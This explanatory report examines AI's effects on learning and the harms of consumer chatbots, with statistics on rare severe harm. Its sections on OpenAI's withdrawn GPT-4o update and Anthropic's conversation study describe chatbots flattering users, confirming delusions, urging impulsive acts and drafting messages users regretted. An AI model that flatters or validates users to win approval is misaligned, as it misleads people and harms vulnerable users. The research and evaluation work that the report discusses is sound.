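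One objection is that an exam without AI tests a situation students will rarely face. Schools let students use calculators, although this probably makes them slower at long division. If AI is always available, what matters is how well people work with it, and by that standard GPT Base was a success.

Bastani and colleagues reply that ChatGPT covers far more skills than a calculator and is much less reliable. The second point is weaker now than it was in 2023, because newer models rarely get school maths wrong. But greater accuracy does not prevent the loss of skill. Strömberg and colleagues cite tests in which Chinese models answered about 90% of homework and practice questions correctly, yet students in the county they studied still did worse in exams.

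Unaided skill still matters when someone has to notice a mistake. The Turkish students often copied wrong answers, and a person who has never learned a method has little chance of catching an error in it. Missing an error does little harm in homework, but in medicine or engineering even rare errors can do serious harm. Bastani and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, which advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they could still fly safely when it failed.

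Some skills also build on others, so a student who copies answers about straight lines may be unable to follow next term's lesson on calculus, or to tell whether an AI's explanation makes sense. The gradual decline in scores on the Chinese monthly exams fits this pattern, although it could also be because students were getting better at having AI do their homework.

At work, using AI seems riskier for beginners than for experienced people. Contractor and Reyes describe a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another study, software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a test taken without AI. Unlike someone who already knows the subject, a beginner has no version of their own to compare with the AI's.

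The objection is more convincing for skills that people need neither to check AI answers nor to learn further skills. Teachers could identify those skills by letting all students use AI in the final exam, whether or not they had practised with it. The exam would include new kinds of problem and some deliberately wrong AI answers. If students who had practised with AI did as well as those who had not, their lower unaided scores would matter much less. Neither Bastani and colleagues nor Contractor and Reyes ran such a test.

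## Consumer chatbots: user approval and rare, severe harm

The Turkish students who copied a chatbot's answers did not notice that they had learned less. Companies that make consumer chatbots rely heavily on users' opinions, so they can miss harm that users don't notice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, partly because trial users had liked it. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering.

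### The update that OpenAI withdrew

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In an early assessment, OpenAI traces the problem to training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes replies, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

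Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of tasks in maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Live comparison with the old version | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers | Staff's own judgement after long use | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |

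The testers' warning was vague. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its release process didn't test for it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few testers' unease against favourable numbers, and it gave the numbers more weight.

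OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company had identified the problem through its monitoring, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned a trial phase with volunteers. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user ratings are good. This last promise addresses the actual mistake because it allows a tester's warning to outweigh good ratings. It is also the hardest to check from outside because the company makes that judgement in private.

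### What live comparisons measure

In a live comparison, or *A/B test*, a company gives different versions of a product to different users, normally at random, and compares the results. This is a randomised trial. The weakness of OpenAI's trial was that it measured ratings and usage, which show whether people like a chatbot's replies but are only proxies for whether the replies do them any good. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

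Approval can rise while harm also rises, partly because the people harmed are so few. Suppose that 80% of users rate a chatbot positively. A new version then harms 0.07% of them, and everyone it harms gives it a negative rating. The share of positive ratings falls by:

0.8 × 0.07 = 0.056 percentage points

Detecting such a small fall with 80% power would take about 8 million ratings of each version, by the formula used for the Kenyan trial. If the new version also pleased one more user in a hundred, the overall rating would rise.

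People may also approve of a reply that harms them. For example, someone who has quarrelled with a partner may enjoy reading that the partner is to blame. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Cheng and colleagues on real conflicts between people, which found that sycophantic models made users less willing to repair the relationship.

### Sorting 1.5 million conversations in private

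Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for this kind of harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from December 12 to 19, 2025. They measured what they call *disempowerment potential*, which takes three forms. A chatbot may confirm a user's false beliefs, such as belief in a government plot. Users may leave moral judgements to it, or let it make personal decisions and write personal messages for them.

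The researchers used a tool called Clio, which lets them study conversations through totals and summaries instead of reading them:

1. A small Claude model removes conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user has malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rates each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form of potential. It also rates four risk factors: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability.
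3. The larger model describes the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. Software groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group without quoting anyone at length.

| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability in the user | About 1 in 300 |
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (1 in 2,100) |
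| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (1 in 5,600) |

The rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Because software made up about 40% of all use, the overall rate is a poor guide to the risk for someone who asks Claude about a marriage.

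In conversations that could distort users' beliefs, Claude more often confirmed suspicions than invented falsehoods, which it rarely did. Users asked for the confirmation and then built on it. In the most serious group, Claude treated everyday events such as technical glitches as proof that someone was persecuting the user. Other users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and the summaries include the phrase "it wasn't me".

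Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, whatever the type of harm. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users seemed to have judged or acted against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. People therefore seem to give lower ratings when they recognise the harm, and someone with a new delusion usually doesn't recognise it.

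This evidence is limited because people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. A broader training signal seems to work better than raw ratings. The researchers tested a *preference model*, which predicts which replies people would prefer and which Anthropic had also trained to favor honest and harmless replies. On 360 invented prompts, using this model to choose replies did not much change how often they were disempowering. A company can thus avoid strongly rewarding such replies, but it would need a more specific signal to discourage them.

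In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common over the year, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around that time, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different users may have started giving ratings. The data can't separate these explanations.

The method also can't show what happened to people afterward. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they did not know whether someone later left a partner, saw a doctor or forgot the exchange. They think their rates of actual harm are probably a lower bound, because people rarely come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong. Mistakes by the rating model could still make the rates too high. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A program that always answered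 "mild" would meet it in all but the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise.

### From shares of users to numbers of people

OpenAI has published estimates per user instead of per conversation. The table uses the shares of users in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and The Decoder's figure of roughly 800 million weekly users. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). That update included no new shares, so the last column uses the 2025 shares, on the assumption that they had not changed.

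| Possible signs | Share of weekly users | People, October 2025 | People, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Multiplying a weekly number by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may show signs in many weeks.

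The estimates are also sensitive to small errors in detection. If a classifier looks for a condition that affects a share p of users, the share it flags is:

flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here s is the share of real cases the classifier catches, and f is the share of other users it wrongly flags. Suppose it flags 0.07% of users. If it catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of other users, the true share is 0.022%, or about 180,000 of 800 million people. If it catches half of the real cases and never flags anyone wrongly, the true share is 0.14%, or about 1.1 million. These error rates are invented, because OpenAI's announcement gives none. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

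In the same announcement, OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory ChatGPT replies in these areas by 65 to 80% in actual use, compared with the version released that August. Clinicians who reviewed replies to difficult conversations found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. Better replies may well have protected people, but these process measures do not show how many came to less harm.

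In a March 2026 study reported by Psychiatric News, outside researchers sent psychotic prompts to several versions of ChatGPT. Every version gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable in a clinic. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent simulations that suggest improvement. GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, and the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas.

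### Why small tests miss rare harm

If a harm affects a share p of users, the chance that a test of n people includes no case at all is:

P(no case) = (1 − p)ⁿ

For a harm that affects 0.07% of users and a test of 1,000 people, this is 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50. The test would miss the harm completely about half the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one case, a company would need:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9993) ≈ 4,300 people

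If a test of n people finds no cases of harm, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If none of 1,000 testers is harmed, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would be 2.4 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

These calculations assume that testers resemble ordinary users, that someone would recognise a case, and that the test lasts long enough. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Showing 4,300 people one reply each would not reveal this.

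Testing vulnerable users helps more than testing more people. If all the harm falls on a vulnerable 1% of users, the rate among them is 7%, and a test of only 42 such people would have a 95% chance of including a case. But it would be unethical to give people in danger a chatbot that testers expect to harm them, and companies may not know in advance which users are vulnerable. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that its new tests simulate long conversations about mental health. Simulation puts no one at risk, but simulated patients were a poor guide to real users in the British trial of medical chatbots.

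### Signs of illness and their causes

OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is the share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them. People had psychotic episodes before chatbots existed, and someone already in a crisis may turn to a chatbot for support. In any one case, the chatbot may have triggered the symptoms, made them worse, had no effect or persuaded the person to get help.

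Bergson and colleagues searched the medical records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. Among patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, they looked for notes that mentioned AI. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse, or 0.013% of the 215,712. In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot had reinforced existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. It had apparently brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

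Bergson and colleagues found recorded cases in 0.013% of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of all users show possible signs in one week. Bergson and colleagues say their figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but because the figures measure different things, their similarity is no evidence that either is right.

Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This is consistent with the idea that GPT-4o, a sycophantic model, did particular damage, but more people were also using chatbots by then, and clinicians may have started asking about them. Clinical notes also include only what patients tell clinicians and clinicians think is worth writing down. According to PsyPost, a Danish study searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 patients for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including common misspellings.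 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of its researchers, told Neuroscience News that the study found only "the tip of the iceberg" and did not prove that chatbots caused the harm.

Individual cases can have several plausible causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions and hallucinations whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers, but she also had a fever and had not slept for a week. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, but his illness was diagnosed as substance-induced. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, stresses that "AI-associated psychosis" is a description, not an established diagnosis.

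OpenAI could test part of the causal question with A/B tests, which it already uses to measure approval, by counting signs of psychosis or mania as well as thumbs-up for each version. If one version doubled the share of users showing these signs in a week from 0.07% to 0.14%, a test with about 34,000 users per version would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a 50% increase with the same probability would take about 112,000 users per version. These are small numbers for a company with 900 million weekly users, but few outsiders could recruit so many people.

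Such a test would compare two versions of ChatGPT, so it would not show how using ChatGPT compares with using no chatbot. It could also mislead if a warmer version encouraged people to talk about symptoms they already had. The company could reduce this problem by also following up with a sample of willing users about their sleep, relationships and health.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness. In this study by OpenAI and MIT, 981 adults used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with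 other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

The differences between these groups were small. The table shows the estimated effects on two of the measures, adjusted for starting scores and time spent with the chatbot.

| Comparison | Loneliness (scale 1–4) | Emotional dependence (scale 1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 |
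| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 |

Voice looks slightly better than text after adjusting for time spent, but the adjustment makes this result hard to interpret. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, so the assigned version affected how long people used it. Comparing only people who spent equal time removes any effect voice has through longer use, and the people compared may no longer be alike in other ways.

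People who used the chatbot for longer each day finished the study lonelier, saw other people less and depended on the chatbot more. This finding attracts the most concern, but it is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Although Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely people were at the start, someone who lost a friend in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) sets out the two questions the researchers registered in advance, which were about voice and topic, not amount of use.

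Across all groups, participants were slightly less lonely at the end and spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or holidays could explain both changes.

The trial also provides little information about extreme use or severe harm. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. A trial of this size has about a 50% chance of missing a harm that affects 0.07% of people.

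Sharma and colleagues cite two newer randomised trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, that found no discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being. These results are a reason to doubt that chatbots relieve loneliness for long, but they are not evidence that chatbots generally make people worse off. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 papers, found that problematic use is associated with mental health symptoms, although, as in the OpenAI and MIT trial, the symptoms may come first.

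### Who finds help and who is vulnerable

In surveys cited in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, roughly 25 to 50% of respondents used chatbots for support, though some of these surveys covered only existing chatbot users. Some Danish psychiatric patients used chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. As with medical advice, chatbots have most to offer people who can't get an appointment.

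These benefits are hard to measure because most of the evidence is what users report. A lonely person may feel better after a conversation and still be just as lonely a month later. But a trial that finds no average benefit can miss a large benefit to a few people, such as someone whom a chatbot persuades to call a crisis line. Such users are as rare in a small trial as users who come to serious harm.

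The studies point to several groups who may be at greater risk:

- **People in the early stages of psychosis.** Of Bergson and colleagues' 28 patients, 17 were having their first episode. This was a much larger share than among psychotic patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use (3 of 17). Clinicians may ask new patients more questions about possible triggers, which could explain part of the difference.
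- **People who attach strongly to others or avoid their own emotions.** They tended to be lonelier at the end of the OpenAI and MIT trial. Those who had used companion chatbots before, or who trusted ChatGPT more, tended to become more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues found these patterns in exploratory analyses, so they need testing in new studies.
- **People with little other support.** In about a quarter of the Claude conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. Signs of actual harm were also more common when users were more vulnerable or more attached to Claude.

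The people who most need someone to talk to may therefore be the most exposed to harm. Blocking them from chatbots could remove their only source of comfort. A better test of a safeguard would measure both how often the model gives an unsafe reply and how many of these people reach a person who can help.

### How severe cases came to light

The public learned about the worst cases mainly from families, clinicians, lawyers and journalists. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her family attributed her anxiety to a job search. In another case, the parents of a 13-year-old girl took away her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months.

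Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises a New York Times survey of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, whose experiences were overwhelmingly negative. One psychologist at Vanderbilt reported seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. That is a quarter of the number Bergson and colleagues found in more than three years of records from the whole centre. The psychologist may see an unusually large number of people with psychosis, but the comparison also suggests that some cases go unrecorded.

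The Australian Psychological Society describes a lawsuit in which the family of a US high school student alleges that ChatGPT guided the teenager to suicide. By February 2026, a court had combined a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement, saying that the first filings often leave out relevant facts. The allegations are unproven, but lawsuits can force a company to hand over records that researchers would otherwise never see.

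Journalists have interviewed users who recovered (as in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*) and people inside the industry. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group reviewing millions of ChatGPT messages could not keep up with the disturbing ones.

Cases that surface in these ways can show that a harm exists and how a conversation led up to it, but not how common it is. A family that finds a chat log may go to a lawyer or reporter, but a family that can't unlock the phone may never suspect a chatbot. The news also rarely covers people whom a chatbot helped through a crisis.

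### What outsiders cannot check

AI companies have the conversations and hospitals know what happened to their patients, but each usually lacks the other's information. Outside researchers usually lack both, so they can't check how often OpenAI's classifiers are wrong, whether signs of crisis became more common during the sycophantic update, or which users showed them.

Anthropic (2026) took a step towards wider access with a pilot that spring, in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations each. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and help with misuse, but had no other control over the findings. In an early result, the Oxford group found that users tended to express positive feelings when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. A model that challenges a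 user's delusion is therefore likely to get worse ratings from that user.

The pilot has limits as a check on severe harm. The three groups studied collaboration, feelings and productivity, not psychiatric crises. They saw only categories and percentages, which depend on how Claude interprets their questions. They could first test their questions on a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories with real Claude data. Such mistakes were hard to find because nobody could read the Claude conversations.

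Linking conversations to medical records would address the more serious gap. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, researchers there and at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment. This could show whether symptoms appeared before the chatbot began to encourage them. The study would cover only people who reach a psychiatrist, so outsiders need figures from the companies to learn about everyone else. OpenAI could publish its classifiers' error rates and the weekly share of users who show signs of crisis with each model version, without releasing any conversations.
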